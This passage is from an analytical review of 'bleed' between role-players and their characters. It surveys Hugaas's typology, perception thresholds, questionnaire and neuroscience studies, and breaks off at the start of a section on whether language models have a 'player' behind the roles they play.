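Under Kemper's definition, players work on this before, during and after the larp. During play they use steering, guiding a character's choices for the player's own reasons. For example, a Black woman who has rarely seen anyone like herself as the heroine of a Regency romance might ask beforehand for a character of high rank. During play she could look for scenes in which other characters court her and take her opinions seriously. Afterwards she would consider which parts of the experience she wants to keep. Kemper would hope that she then feels more entitled to respect in her ordinary life.

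The term therefore covers how the player uses the transferred feeling and benefits from it, as well as the transfer itself. The player of a confident white aristocrat might carry home the same sense of entitlement, but nobody would call it emancipatory. The term would also not fit if the Black player brought the feeling home and it made her daily life more painful because people there still treated her as they always had. In both cases a feeling passes from character to player, but whether it emancipates depends on the player's circumstances before the larp and on what happens later.

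Kemper can describe her experience of her own larp in detail and is well placed to say whether it was liberating, but her essay can't show how often other players would benefit. Because the method includes preparation and evaluation, the essay also can't separate the effect of playing the character from the effect of thinking carefully about one's life for several weeks.

### One experience, several names

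By 2018 one experience could count as several types of bleed. The player in the Regency example might go home fond of the man who played her suitor, more confident in company and convinced that she has put up with too much. Her fondness is emotional bleed and perhaps romantic bleed. Her confidence may turn out to be ego bleed, and the whole experience may be emancipatory bleed. Her new conviction is a thought. Bowman's definition of bleed includes thoughts, but they had no separate type.

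Hugaas later complained that the types were mostly disconnected from one another. They are also defined by different criteria. "Emotional" and "ego" describe what crosses between player and character, though Beltrán also used "ego" for medium- and long-term effects on personality. "Romantic" picks out feelings by the kind of relationship they belong to, and "emancipatory" depends on whether the result helps someone whom society has marginalised. A researcher who counted each type separately could record the Regency player four times, and might have to wait months to know whether two of the labels applied.

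## 2019 to 2026: Hugaas's ordering of the types

In January 2019 Hugaas, a Norwegian game designer, published *Investigating Types of Bleed in Larp* on Nordiclarp.org and named two kinds of bleed that Bowman's wider definition already allowed for. Bowman quotes his description of procedural bleed, which covers "gestures, bearing, ticks, or any other kind of physical action" that starts in either player or character and appears in the other. A man who plays a sergeant all weekend may stand in a supermarket queue on Monday with his feet apart and his hands behind his back. In the other direction, a trained dancer may keep her good posture while playing a starving beggar.

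Procedural bleed is easy to confuse with practice. Someone who fences in character for a month becomes a better fencer because she has been practising, and a character who is supposed to be a master swordsman has no real skill to pass on. The sergeant's stance is a better example of procedural bleed, because the player adopted it to portray somebody else and kept it when he no longer needed it. Hugaas's later work nevertheless includes physical abilities and motor skills among the things that can cross between player and character.

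Memetic bleed is the crossing of ideas, opinions, convictions and values between player and character. An opponent of the death penalty might play a hanging judge who keeps finding reasons for mercy. Or a player might spend a long campaign as a member of a religious order that condemns idle talk, and afterwards find her colleagues' chatter faintly wrong, although she shares none of the order's theology.

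The name comes from "meme", the word the biologist Richard Dawkins used in 1976 for a unit of culture that people pass on by imitation. In the definition that Hugaas repeats from 2019, memes carry an "idea, behaviour, thought, belief, ethical conviction, or similar cognitive construct" between player and character. Since this list includes behaviour, the two new types overlap. A sergeant's salute, for example, is both a gesture and a piece of military culture. The 2019 definition also covered "memeplexes", whole structures of memes such as the order's theology, which could pass between players and characters in a group. By 2024 Hugaas thought this part might be outdated.

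### Memetic bleed and the moral panics

The idea that a game could change people's opinions without their noticing made some role-players uneasy, because outsiders had accused their hobby of something similar. An American student disappeared in 1979 and later killed himself, and fundamentalist groups began a long campaign against tabletop role-playing, now known as the Satanic Panic, in which they linked the games to witchcraft, demon worship and violence. In Sweden, the book *De övergivnas armé* (1997) claimed that people were using role-playing games to brainwash the young. Hugaas says that others quickly disproved or discarded such claims, but he acknowledges that one could read memetic bleed as support for them.

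This objection is that the idea might harm the hobby, which gives no reason to think it false. Memetic bleed is also a much weaker claim than the campaigners'. They alleged a deliberate programme of brainwashing, but a player can warm to monarchy after a year of playing a monarchist without anyone directing her, and she could just as easily have played a republican.

Still, role-players who hope that games can change people for the better cannot entirely dismiss the worry. Hugaas and Bowman list "paradigm shifting" and "expansion of worldview" among the ways role-playing can transform players. If one game can make a player's views more generous without her noticing, another could presumably make them harsher in the same way.

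### Three components and four complexes

By the early 2020s, at least seven types of bleed had been named, but no one had explained how they fitted together. Hugaas proposed an explanation in a 2022 master's thesis and published a revised version in 2024. He starts from a rough working definition, "some aspect that spills over from player to character or vice versa", and checks each existing type against it.

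Only design bleed fails. Ida Toft and Sabine Harrer introduced the term in 2020 for the influence of designers' standpoints on the games they make. For instance, a designer who grew up poor might make the villain of every game a landlord without planning to. Her experience has shaped the fiction, but she isn't playing the landlord, and whoever does play him need not share her view. Hugaas considers the idea valuable but leaves it out because it concerns the design process.

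The definition excludes little else, since almost anything can be "some aspect". However, it doesn't easily fit Montola's indirect bleed, such as when a player feels guilty about a character who feels no remorse. Perhaps a belief about who is to blame crosses over, and the guilt follows from it. Some indirect bleed would then be partly memetic, but the model has no separate category for feelings that the character lacked.

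Hugaas then sorts the remaining types into two levels, basic components and higher complexes. A basic component is a building block of more complicated experiences. A higher complex combines several components "and/or" goes beyond the crossing itself, for example by adding a use for it. The table below illustrates all seven types with one invented role, a ship's doctor in a long larp campaign.

| Type | Level | What crosses or changes | What the doctor's player might notice |
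|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional | Component | Feelings | She feels a stab of dread when somebody coughs |
| Memetic | Component | Ideas, opinions, convictions and values | She now thinks that doctors should always tell patients the truth |
| Procedural | Component | Bearing, gestures, motor skills, habits and other bodily states | She rolls up her sleeves before any difficult conversation |
| Relationship | Complex | Aspects of a social relationship | She keeps looking after the man who played the cabin boy |
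| Ego | Complex | Personality traits and archetypal qualities | The healer's calm becomes part of her own character |
| Emancipatory | Complex | Relief from the effects of marginalisation | People rarely trust her with authority, and having had it on board makes this easier to bear |
| Identity | Complex | The player's sense of self | She comes to see herself as someone others can rely on |

Relationship bleed counts as a complex because it combines components, while emancipatory bleed counts as one mainly because of what it does for the player. Hugaas accepts that no type is entirely basic or entirely complex, but says he needs the distinction to make the model useful.

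Hugaas also reclassified ego bleed. In *A Conceptual Model of Bleed* (2022), a seminar talk based on the thesis, he listed it as a fourth basic component, but in the 2024 paper he classified it as a complex. The change makes sense because a trait such as calmness seems to consist of feelings, convictions and habits, the three remaining components. But no finding prompted the change, and another theorist could reverse it.

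Hugaas built the model from earlier writing on bleed and established theories of identity. He acknowledges that he gathered no new data, and offers the model as a framework for others to test. In much of the paper, he argues that it is compatible with the work of Erikson, Jung, Piaget and others, but this compatibility is only modest support for it. Jung traced the self partly to inherited archetypes, whereas the sociologist Sheldon Stryker traced it to people's roles in social groups, so a model compatible with both probably contains little that either would have denied.

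### A romance taken apart

In the model, what a player experiences as a single kind of bleed can contain several components. Suppose Ines plays a lighthouse keeper and Marek a shipwrecked sailor. Their characters fall in love over a weekend, and Ines drives home unable to stop thinking about him.

The emotional component is the easiest to find, since Ines misses Marek and is delighted when he sends a message. There may also be a memetic component. The sailor never lied to the keeper, and Ines trusts Marek's word, although she has known him for only two days and he was in character for most of that time. The procedural component might be that she reached for his hand in the car park, as the keeper used to do with the sailor on the rocks. Hugaas would call the combination relationship bleed and, more specifically, romantic bleed.

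An interviewer who knew the model could ask Ines about each component separately, instead of asking whether she had experienced bleed and hearing only about her feelings. The components might also fade at different rates. If Ines reminded herself that the designer wrote the sailor as honest, she might trust Marek less, but she would probably still miss him, and the habit of reaching for his hand might last until she noticed it. Hugaas doesn't predict any of this, but results like these would show whether the components are really separate.

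If all three always appeared and disappeared together, there would be less reason to call them building blocks, because they might just be three descriptions of being in love.

The division also leaves out what the two players share, because all three components belong to Ines. Hugaas's definition requires only that "aspects" of a relationship cross over, so Ines's side is enough for relationship bleed even if nothing crossed over for Marek. But suppose Marek also reached for her hand, and each now expects the other to call every evening. Adding up the components in each of them doesn't quite describe this arrangement, which neither could have brought out of the game alone.

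The model also doesn't show when a set of components amounts to one complex rather than another. If Ines had always believed that she was attracted only to women, the same weekend might lead her to reconsider, and Hugaas would then call her experience identity bleed as well. As in 2018, one experience can belong to several types, but the overlap is now deliberate.

### Identity bleed

Identity bleed is Hugaas's own addition. It is the effect of bleed on a player's sense of self, which in his view combines many identities. He considers Beltrán's ego bleed a subcategory of it. Ego bleed concerns inner traits and archetypes, while identity bleed also covers identities that depend on a person's place among other people, such as being a nurse or a Norwegian. He cites players' own accounts of exploring sexual orientation and gender through characters as evidence that such effects occur.

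One mechanism he suggests is identity verification, which comes from identity theory, a branch of social psychology that Stryker founded. It occurs when the way people see themselves matches the way others see them, and it usually feels good. For example, a trans woman who has told nobody might play a woman in a larp, where everyone treats her as one for a weekend. The recognition is directed at her character, but it matches how she already sees herself. Afterwards she may be more likely to act on that identity and may try harder to have others recognise it.

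The theory fits the ship's doctor less well. Hugaas reports that, according to identity theorists, people react negatively to a mismatch even when others think better of them than they do of themselves. A player who thinks she is useless in a crisis should therefore feel uncomfortable when she is praised all weekend for her calm. She would have to change her opinion of herself before the praise could verify it.

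He also concedes that some changes in self-image happen without any bleed. A nervous speaker who makes a rousing speech in character learns that she can speak in public, and nothing needs to cross over from the character because she made the speech herself. Yet he counts it as identity bleed when a player discovers in character that she is resilient and makes this part of her sense of self. The two cases look very similar, since the resilience was also the player's own. A clearer case of identity bleed would be a player who starts to think of herself as resilient because the script gave her character an easy victory, since that belief would come from the fiction.

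### The bleed perception threshold

Some role-players say they experience a great deal of bleed at every event, and others say they never have any. Hugaas doubts that anyone is exempt, because he sees bleed as closely connected to the processes by which people's identities constantly form and change. He thinks players who report none have probably had bleed too weak to notice. He calls the intensity at which it becomes noticeable the bleed perception threshold.

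The threshold differs from player to player and changes with time and circumstances. Hugaas draws a hypothetical graph of someone who notices bleed for most of an event, notices none for a short while afterwards, and then notices it again. He expects emotional bleed to have the lowest threshold. Procedural bleed might have a high one, because people are largely unaware of procedural memory, which stores skills such as riding a bicycle. The man who played the sergeant knows when he is still angry, but he may not notice that he still has the sergeant's stance until his wife tells him. If this is right, we can infer little about how common the other types are from the large literature on emotional bleed.

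A player who believes she never experiences bleed might also be slower to notice it. In the later paper, Hugaas adds that reports depend on whether players know the concept, whether their community accepts such experiences, and whether they want to share something personal. These are good reasons to doubt a player who reports no bleed, but they don't all concern the threshold, since a player may notice a crush and choose not to mention it.

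So far the idea is modest and plausible, but Hugaas has also become more confident that bleed is universal. In the 2024 paper he thought it "unlikely" that any player could be exempt. In the later one he writes that bleed "will always be part of any role-playing experience". He still relies on theories in which the self is constantly changing, and these don't show that bleed is universal. A player's sense of self may well change during a larp, but it may also change during a long train journey, so the change alone doesn't show that a character caused it.

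It is hard to think of an observation that could count against the universal claim. Under the theory, a player notices bleed only when its intensity exceeds her threshold, so if she reports none, the intensity must have been below the threshold. Nobody can measure either quantity, and the threshold can vary between players and from hour to hour, so any pattern of reports fits the claim. But a report of no bleed fits equally well with an intensity of zero, which is the possibility Hugaas wants to exclude.

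Hugaas compares unnoticed bleed to a sound that a person fails to hear because another sound covers it, because of age, or because no human could hear it. A microphone can show that the sound is there even if nobody hears it, and an audiologist can find a listener's threshold by playing tones of known loudness and asking which ones she heard. Role-playing scholars have players' reports of bleed but no independent way to detect it.

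Hugaas also compares the bleed threshold to the pain threshold, which suggests instead that unnoticed bleed cannot exist. When someone touches a plate whose heat is below the pain threshold, most people would say there is no pain. Whether unnoticed bleed can exist therefore depends on whether bleed is more like a sound or more like a pain. Hugaas says one of bleed's "defining attributes" is that it is subjectively experienced and self-reported, which makes it seem more like a pain. Unnoticed bleed makes sense only if bleed is a change that the player can undergo without feeling it.

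Researchers could look for such changes without asking about bleed. An organiser might randomly assign players to royalist and republican roles and give everyone the same questionnaire about monarchy a month before and a month after the game. If the royalist players moved towards monarchy relative to the republican players, even among those who said they had noticed no change, that would be good evidence of unnoticed memetic bleed. For procedural bleed, judges could watch films of the players walking before and after the game and guess who had played the soldiers.

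A series of well-designed studies that found no difference would count against the universal claim, at least for the type of bleed they studied. A defender could reply that another type had occurred instead, so she would have to specify beforehand which one she expected. Hugaas proposes future work on a Bleed Intensity Scale, which would measure the subjective experience of bleed. The scale could help to compare players who notice bleed, but it couldn't detect bleed that nobody experiences.

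### Rejection and integration

In *Bleed as Intrapersonal Conflict*, published in issue 19 of the *International Journal of Role-Playing* in June 2026, Hugaas tries to explain why bleed often feels unsettling and what players do about it. He borrows the biological concept of homeostasis, the steady internal state that a body maintains. When a person gets too hot, the body detects the change and responds by sweating. This is negative feedback, because the response opposes the disturbance. In positive feedback, the response increases the disturbance until it reaches some end, as in childbirth.

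Hugaas finds a counterpart in role-playing for each part of this cycle. The disturbance is a gap between the player's established sense of self and the self she experienced in the game. She detects it consciously if the bleed is above her perception threshold and unconsciously if it is below. She compares the new experience with her self-schemas, her organised beliefs about herself. If the gap is too large, she responds with what he calls bleed management, which can be rejection or integration.

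Hugaas's example is a player whose character had different religious or political beliefs from her own. In rejection, she reinforces the convictions she held before the game. In integration, she explores the character's beliefs with curiosity and adopts some or all of them. She can also do both at once. The player in the religious order example might keep her dislike of idle talk and become more firmly atheist than before. Hugaas lists several activities that can support integration, including creative expression, intellectual analysis and talking with other people, and he thinks it also helps if a player's community gives her permission to change.

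The comparison with childbirth is loose. A mother's body largely returns to its earlier state after the birth, but after integration the player settles into a new state, which is more like changing the setting on a thermostat. The idea of rejection is more useful because it covers a case that a simple picture of spillover would miss, in which a character's beliefs can lead the player to hold the opposite ones more strongly.

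This makes the royalist experiment harder to interpret. Hugaas could call it integration if the royalists' players moved towards monarchy and rejection if they moved away from it. If their average view didn't change, half might have moved each way. He even doubts that a player could reject an experience without some shift in her sense of self. To test the theory, a researcher would need to predict which players will integrate and which will reject. A possible starting point is Hugaas's view that defences which protect a person's identity can push her towards rejection. People with strong political identities should then reject a royalist character's views more often than people who have never thought about the monarchy.

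He also suggests that players who recover from one difficult experience may cope better with the next, and asks whether experienced players have less bleed. A survey wouldn't settle this even if experienced players reported less bleed, because they might have the same amount and have stopped noticing it. Researchers would do better to ask how long these players take to recover from the bleed they do notice.

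Hugaas concentrates on bleed-out because it can change the player and not just the performance. This is persuasive as far as the self is concerned, since a character usually stops existing when the game ends, while the player takes any changes into ordinary life. But he writes of the "social implications" for the player, and bleed-in can have serious social implications too, as it did for the player whom Bill Maxwell threw out of his game. If Waern is right that putting more of oneself into a character makes bleed-out more likely, bleed-in may also be an early step towards the changes that concern Hugaas most.

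### Characters that belong to everyone

Nearly everything in Hugaas's model happens between one player and one character. In *The RPG Self* (2025), Bastarrachea Magnani proposes a different view. As the game master of long tabletop campaigns, he had played a large cast of characters and experienced bleed from them. He also found that his players' personal problems, which he only partly knew about, had entered the story.

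*The RPG Self* uses Jung's idea of constellation. Jung said that a person is "constellated" when a situation has activated some of her complexes and she is ready to react in a definite way. Bastarrachea Magnani suggests that a role-playing character is a cluster of such complexes, but one that everyone at the table helps to form. He uses "RPG Self" for the self that emerges during play from this shared material and from the collective unconscious. On this view, bleed is a flow of meaning among all the participants, which individuals notice in themselves.

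This idea can be useful even to a reader who doubts that a collective unconscious exists. In a hypothetical game, a game master whose father has recently died unintentionally gives an innkeeper her own grief. One player's knight comforts the innkeeper, and the player goes home sad and telephones his father. In Hugaas's terms, the game master experiences bleed-in and the player experiences bleed-out. Both descriptions are correct, but neither includes the grief's whole route from the game master, through the innkeeper and the knight, to the player. Ines and Marek's evening calls are a similar case.

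The collective picture has its own difficulties. The player might have been just as sad if a cheerful game master had acted the scene well, so the story alone doesn't show that her grief affected him. Bastarrachea Magnani also writes that the form bleed takes, and the threshold for noticing it, depend on the constellation. But we can identify a constellation only by its effects, so this adds another unknown to a theory that already had too many. And if a character belonged equally to everyone, it would be unclear whose bleed-in had shaped it. It seems better to read the claim about ownership as a claim about influence. The knight's player still decides what the knight does, but other people have helped shape the character.

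Bastarrachea Magnani's main concern is consent. If characters absorb material from the whole group and remain with people between sessions, players can't foresee everything they are agreeing to at the start. He wants groups to share responsibility for the characters and to check before, during and between sessions how much emotional strain each person can tolerate, including the game master, who may have to sustain a dozen personalities for years. He suspects that game masters learn with practice to manage bleed, because otherwise they couldn't switch between so many characters, but he knows of no study of this.

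He asks for statistics on which types of bleed game masters experience most, how long the effects last, and whether larp differs from tabletop play. His own campaigns cannot provide them, because he made sense of what had happened only years afterwards, when it would have been difficult to tell which of the story's troubles had come from his players and which from him.

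## 2018 to 2026: explaining and measuring the two directions

A player who is unusually kind to a friend's character on Friday and still misses that character on Monday seems to have experienced bleed-in and then bleed-out. But both terms may simply describe how close she feels to the people in her games. If the directions are separate, something should increase one without the other. If players only have a general sense of overlap with their characters, those who report a lot of bleed-in should also report a lot of bleed-out. Likewise, if the types are separate, a player should be able to have a lot of emotional bleed and little memetic bleed.

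### Feelings that attach to the wrong person

In *Bleed-out on the Brain*, Leonard and Thurman try to explain how a feeling about a character becomes a feeling about its player. They collected no data of their own, and most of the experiments they use did not involve role-playing.

Their explanation starts with hormones and the brain. Acute stress probably releases oxytocin. In one experiment, men given this hormone as a nasal spray became more willing to take social risks. Two players whose characters defend a gate together may therefore come to trust each other. Pleasant scenes also activate the brain's reward system, so a player learns to expect pleasure from the same company. Rejection has the opposite effect. In another experiment, people played a ball game over a computer network. When the other "players", actually a program, stopped throwing them the ball, activity rose in a brain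 region that responds to the distress of physical pain. People often react to rejection by lashing out or withdrawing, and a player whose character has been an outcast all weekend might do either at the party afterwards.

The player then has to interpret what her body is doing. According to the two-factor theory of emotion, a person who notices her heart racing looks for a cause and can pick the wrong one. Men who met a female researcher on a rickety bridge were more likely to phone her later than men who met her on a safe one, perhaps because they mistook fear for attraction. In a larp, a player's heart may race because of a duel between two characters, and she may attribute it to her feelings about the other player.

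This explanation covers feelings about other players, and so emotional and relationship bleed, but it doesn't explain how someone who plays a monarchist might come to share the character's views. It works equally well in reverse. A player who arrives furious about a parking ticket may think the innkeeper's tone is annoying her, and her character then shouts at the innkeeper. That would be bleed-in, produced by the same kind of mistake. If so, a single process produces bleed in both directions, and people who often mistake the source of their feelings should have more of both.

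A mistake about causes should also disappear when the person notices it. The player of The Man in *The Journey* knew where his fear came from but still felt it. The learned associations in Leonard and Thurman's account fit his case better, because someone can learn to tense up at another person's face without believing anything false about that person.

They add a more general reason to expect bleed, from the game researchers Petri Lankoski and Simo Järvelä. According to the theory of embodied cognition, thinking relies on the body's own systems for moving and feeling. A player feels fear with the same body in and out of character, so some blurring between her and her character is unavoidable.

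### Does self-control run out?

Leonard and Thurman think a player can limit bleed-out by carefully reminding herself that the anger is her character's. This takes self-control, which they treat as a limited resource that runs down over a day. Making choices, holding back emotions and keeping up an appearance all use it up, and larpers do these things for hours. By Sunday afternoon, a player might have too little left to keep a feud from carrying over into real life. They suggest rooms where players can recover with snacks, sugary drinks, meditation or something funny, but warn that stepping out of character for a break may also use up self-control.

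The resource theory was already in doubt when Leonard and Thurman wrote. In *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues (2016) had 23 laboratories test more than 2,000 participants to see whether people who had just exerted self-control did worse on a second task that needed it. The average effect was close to zero. Kathleen Vohs, who co-wrote several of the studies that Leonard and Thurman rely on, then led a test in 36 laboratories with about 3,500 participants. *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021) again found an effect near zero.

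These experiments used tasks lasting minutes, whereas a larp can last days, and an exhausted player may well find it harder to keep her temper. But there is now little reason to think that a brief effort drains a common supply of self-control, or that a sugary drink refills it. The rest of the explanation doesn't depend on this claim, since people could misplace their feelings even when fully rested.

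### Actors and television viewers in the scanner

Researchers on bleed often cite *The neuroscience of Romeo and Juliet* (2019), in which Brown, Cockett and Yuan studied brain activity during acting. They scanned 15 actors with an average age of 21, all from the same university theatre programme. The actors had trained in a psychological style of acting, which suited the scanner because they had to lie still. They silently answered questions such as whether they would go to a party uninvited. They did this in four separate scans, answering as themselves, as Romeo or Juliet at the time of the balcony scene, for a close friend, and as themselves with a British accent.

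The actors took about a minute on average to get into character, and afterwards rated how fully they had been in character at 7.5 out of 10. When they answered in character rather than as themselves, activity fell across the brain, particularly along the midline of the frontal lobe, in areas that people also use when they think about themselves. Brown and colleagues suggest that this may represent a "loss of self".

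Loss of self during a performance is closer to immersion than to bleed. An actor could go home in love after playing Juliet even if she stayed fully aware of herself onstage, and she could lose herself completely in the role without being changed afterward. Brown and colleagues used different questions in each scan so that an actor's memory of one answer wouldn't influence her answer from another perspective. Such an influence would have spoiled their comparison, but researchers studying bleed would want to measure it, for example by comparing how actors answer as themselves before and after answering as Juliet.

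In *Becoming the King in the North*, Broom, Chavez and Wagner (2021) studied television viewers instead. They scanned the brains of 19 *Game of Thrones* fans while the fans judged how well traits described themselves, nine friends and nine characters from the series. In general, a region in the middle of the frontal lobe responded more strongly to the self than to anyone else. But among fans who tended to identify strongly with fictional characters, its response to the characters was more like its response to the self, especially for the characters they liked best.

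This is good evidence for overlap, but it doesn't show in which direction, if any, bleed occurred. A fan's idea of Jon Snow may resemble her idea of herself because she has become more like him, because she imagines him as being like her, or because she chose a favourite who was already like her. The fans also weren't playing Jon Snow, and people can feel overlap with a character without playing one. In an experiment by Daniel Batson and colleagues, cited in *Distinct effects of empathy on self–other processing*, people asked to empathise with a fictional character reported more overlap with that character.

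### Three months of *Dungeons & Dragons*

The most direct attempt to measure the two directions separately is a bleed questionnaire that Scholte Albers (2023) wrote for her master's thesis at Tilburg University, *But I am a wizard*, and tried on players of *Dungeons & Dragons*. She and her supervisor, de Wit, later published the study in the *International Journal of Role-Playing* as *Bleed in Dungeons & Dragons*. The thesis and the article report on the same 42 people, so they count as one study.

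Her prediction started from the idea that players build characters out of stored knowledge. Someone who has watched television barbarians knows roughly how a barbarian should look and behave. Where players' knowledge of the character runs out, they fill the gaps from their own lives, which produces bleed-in. When they learn something new from the game, they carry it back into their own lives, which produces bleed-out. She therefore expected more bleed-in when characters resemble their players, who can reuse much of themselves, and more bleed-out when characters are unfamiliar and players have more to learn.

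To test this, Scholte Albers and de Wit recruited players from four online communities and Reddit. The players had no fixed group or continuing plot, and between sessions they could also role-play by typing to each other. After everyone took a popular online personality test, the researchers randomly assigned each player to create a new character with a similar personality, an opposite one, or an idealised one that turned at least one of the player's weaknesses into a strength. The researchers admit that the test has little scientific standing and used it mainly to give people ideas. They never checked whether the characters stayed similar or opposite once play began.

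After three months of play, the participants filled in a questionnaire with nine statements about each direction. One bleed-in statement was that a troubled mood at the start of a session often shows in the character. One bleed-out statement was that emotions from the game often linger afterwards. The table gives the average scores on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Character | Players | Bleed-in | Bleed-out |
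|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 18 | 3.07 | 2.78 |
| Idealised | 13 | 3.31 | 3.19 |
| Opposite | 11 | 3.22 | 3.49 |

With similar characters, bleed-in was significantly higher than bleed-out, which the researchers took as support for their prediction. There was no significant difference with idealised or opposite characters. But the two scores in each row are hard to compare because they come from different statements. People may find it easier to agree that their characters share their politics than that a character has changed the way they carry themselves. A higher bleed-in score wouldn't necessarily mean that more had crossed from player to character.

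Comparing the groups down each column avoids this problem and gives a different result. Players of similar characters had the lowest average bleed-in, although similarity was predicted to strengthen it. The bleed-in averages barely differ, and the analysis found no effect of character type on them. Bleed-out rose from similar to idealised to opposite characters, a statistically significant trend. Character type alone accounted for about 11% of the variation in bleed-out. The article's discussion section gives this figure as 41.2%, but the results section reports 41.2% for immersion.

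This trend is the study's best evidence that the bleed-out statements measured more than how close people felt to their characters. If they had measured only closeness, players whose characters resembled them should have scored highest, but they scored lowest. Some players of opposite characters also said they found it hard to connect with those characters. One participant saw the character as a friend rather than as part of themselves.

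Another explanation, which Scholte Albers and de Wit point out, is that players may notice bleed more easily when the character is very different from them, as Hugaas's perception threshold would suggest. They also suggest that a difficult character leaves less self-control for keeping feelings apart, but this relies on the troubled resource theory. Practice is a simpler possibility, since one of the bleed-out statements is about gaining skills such as confidence and leadership. Only 11 people played opposite characters, so the trend also needs to be replicated.

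By contrast, players who reported more immersion also reported more bleed in both directions. Immersion accounted for 17% of the variation in bleed-in and 41% in bleed-out, as would be expected if some people are generally more absorbed in their characters. The researchers think immersion works partly through self-presence, the feeling that what happens to the character is happening to you. The thesis reports that this indirect effect was not significant for bleed-in, but the article does not include that result. Players reported immersion and bleed in the same survey, so those who loved the campaign might have given high answers to everything.

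Hours spent in character had no clear connection with bleed in either direction. Scholte Albers and de Wit conclude that intensity matters more than duration. However, they measured bleed only once, at the end, so they can't show whether it grew, faded or peaked in the second week. They chose a single survey because repeated questions might have changed how people played.

The written answers are sometimes more informative than the scores. One player said they spoke up less in role-play when they were feeling down, which is a clear case of bleed-in. Another had made an idealised character who was not a people pleaser, and reported becoming more confident about saying no in everyday life. That could be ego bleed-out. But a researcher had asked for a character without one of the player's own weaknesses, so the change could also have come from thinking about that weakness for three months.

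### One scale or two?

The pattern of answers is also relevant to whether the two directions are separate. Cronbach's alpha, a common check on questionnaires, measures how consistently people answer a group of statements and normally runs from 0 to 1. The bleed-out statements scored .88, which is good, and all 18 statements together scored .89. The bleed-in statements scored .66, which many researchers would consider too low, so the bleed-in scale doesn't clearly measure any one thing.

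This may be due to the statements rather than the concept. Four of the nine don't describe anything passing from player to character. One is about being grateful when other players make clear which actions are their characters', and another is about feeling more connected to a character when acting out its movements. A player could agree with both and never experience bleed-in. The statements about mood, politics and liking a friend's character fit the definition much better.

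Scholte Albers also ran a factor analysis, which looks for groups of statements that people tend to answer alike. She found four groups, but they all mixed the two directions and didn't match her four types of bleed (emotional, social, cognitive and behavioural). One group consisted entirely of statements about emotion, covering the player's happy and troubled moods entering the character and a character's troubles making the player feel worse. This gives a little support to emotional bleed as a type that runs in both directions. But the statement about a character's happiness making the player happier belonged to a different group, and 42 people are very few for a factor analysis of 18 statements.

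She then analysed the nine bleed-out statements alone and found that they formed a single group, which justifies adding them into one score. This analysis can't show that bleed-out is separate from bleed-in, because it included no bleed-in statements. Combining feelings, beliefs and bearing into one score makes sense only if these types of bleed tend to occur together, which is a point in favour of a general tendency.

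Psychologists working independently on pretence wrote a similar questionnaire. In *Identity Fusion between Imaginary Characters and Oneself During Moral Dilemmas*, Holmes, Zhang and colleagues (2025) start from the idea of a "cognitive quarantine" between pretence and reality. For example, a child using a banana as a telephone can pretend to take a call from the Nobel committee without expecting a real prize. The researchers call leaks through this quarantine "cognitive permeation", and their questionnaire covers leaks in both directions.

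In Holmes and colleagues' first study, 80 people, each working alone and in one sitting, created a *Dungeons & Dragons* character online and described what it would do in five moral dilemmas with a fantasy setting. They then rated their own permeation and how fused they felt with the character, partly using pictures in which a self and a character overlapped to different degrees. Over two studies, permeation strongly predicted fusion. This may show that leaks change people's identities, as Holmes and colleagues think. But someone who feels at one with a character is also likely to say yes to questions about leaks, so both measures may reflect the same sense of overlap.

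According to Scholte Albers and de Wit, the permeation statements formed a single scale in the first of these studies but two in the second, one for each direction. This result supports two directions better than anything in their own factor analysis. But the split could be due to wording, because statements about influence on a character are worded differently from statements about influence on oneself, and people may give similar answers to similarly worded statements. The evidence would be stronger if something other than wording affected the two scales differently. Character type may have done this in the *Dungeons & Dragons* study, where it was related to bleed-out and not to bleed-in, but the bleed-in scale was weak and could have hidden an effect.

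### A concept from inside the hobby

Questionnaire answers also depend on what people already believe about bleed. Scholte Albers notes that the word is well known among *Dungeons & Dragons* players, and that some of her participants may have used their own definition, in which bleed is always bad. Her survey also asked for examples of bleed into and out of the character, and players who have learned that bleed has two directions can easily sort their memories of a session into those two categories.

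A sceptic could argue that bleed is partly a product of the people who described it. White (2020) gives this view some support in *The Discourse of Player Safety in the Forge Diaspora, 2003-2013*, suggesting that the Nordic larp community's account of bleed may be an example of a group reshaping its ideas while those ideas influence what the group does. Vi åker jeep, for instance, designed its games to produce the bleed it described. White thinks the impulse to design for bleed may have culminated in *Kapo* (2011), a larp about a concentration camp in a near-future Denmark, which led to a public debate about players' safety.

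White doesn't conclude that bleed is imaginary, and that wouldn't follow, since people are still frightened when a designer frightens them deliberately. The sceptical reading is more persuasive about the categories than about the experiences. Players may really go home upset, even if "bleed-out" groups together fear, guilt, tiredness and affection, which have little in common except the name a community gave them.

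Reports from outsiders are some evidence against the stronger claim that players have these experiences only because they have learned to expect them. White points out that Gary Alan Fine described tabletop players' "overinvolvement" in their characters in 1983, 24 years before anyone used the term "bleed", though White considers the two related but not quite the same. Many of Bowman's American interviewees recognised the experience without knowing the word, and Waern's *Dragon Age* players wrote about their heartbreak on ordinary gaming forums.

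Holmes and colleagues are only partly outsiders, since they had read Bowman's definition of bleed and found it helpful, though they say they planned their work around theories from psychology. Most of their first participants came from a general recruitment site rather than a larp community. These participants could still report bleed in both directions, but the researchers had suggested both to them in the questionnaire.

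The most reliable evidence would come from experiments that don't depend on people reporting bleed. Research by Meyer and colleagues, cited in *Could Acting Training Improve Social Cognition and Emotional Control?* (McDonald, Goldstein and Kanske, 2020), comes close for the outward direction. In it, simulating another person shifted people's knowledge of themselves towards that person. The participants weren't role-players, but a feeling of overlap alone wouldn't explain this shift. For the inward direction, a researcher could put half of a group of players in a bad mood before a session, give everyone equally cheerful characters, and have observers who didn't know about the moods rate how the characters behaved.

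## 2023 onwards: who would be the player in a language model?

An experimenter can put a language model through the same scene hundreds of times, with and without a role, which no larp organiser can do with a player. But anyone looking for bleed must first decide what in the model corresponds to the player. It could be the underlying network (the weights and the calculation that uses them) or the default assistant, or there might be no player at all.

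### Characters without a player

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) described chat systems as role-players so that people could discuss the systems' behaviour without treating them as human. The network receives a hidden text that introduces a helpful assistant, and continues the conversation as that character plausibly would. The conversation can add to this description or override it, so a user can lead the system into a very different role.

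Shanahan and colleagues admit that the comparison with an actor is imperfect, because an actor studies a part in advance and the network never commits to one. In their example, a person playing twenty questions picks an object at the start and sticks to it, but a chat system only produces answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the system will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. They therefore think the system is more like a performer in improvised theatre.

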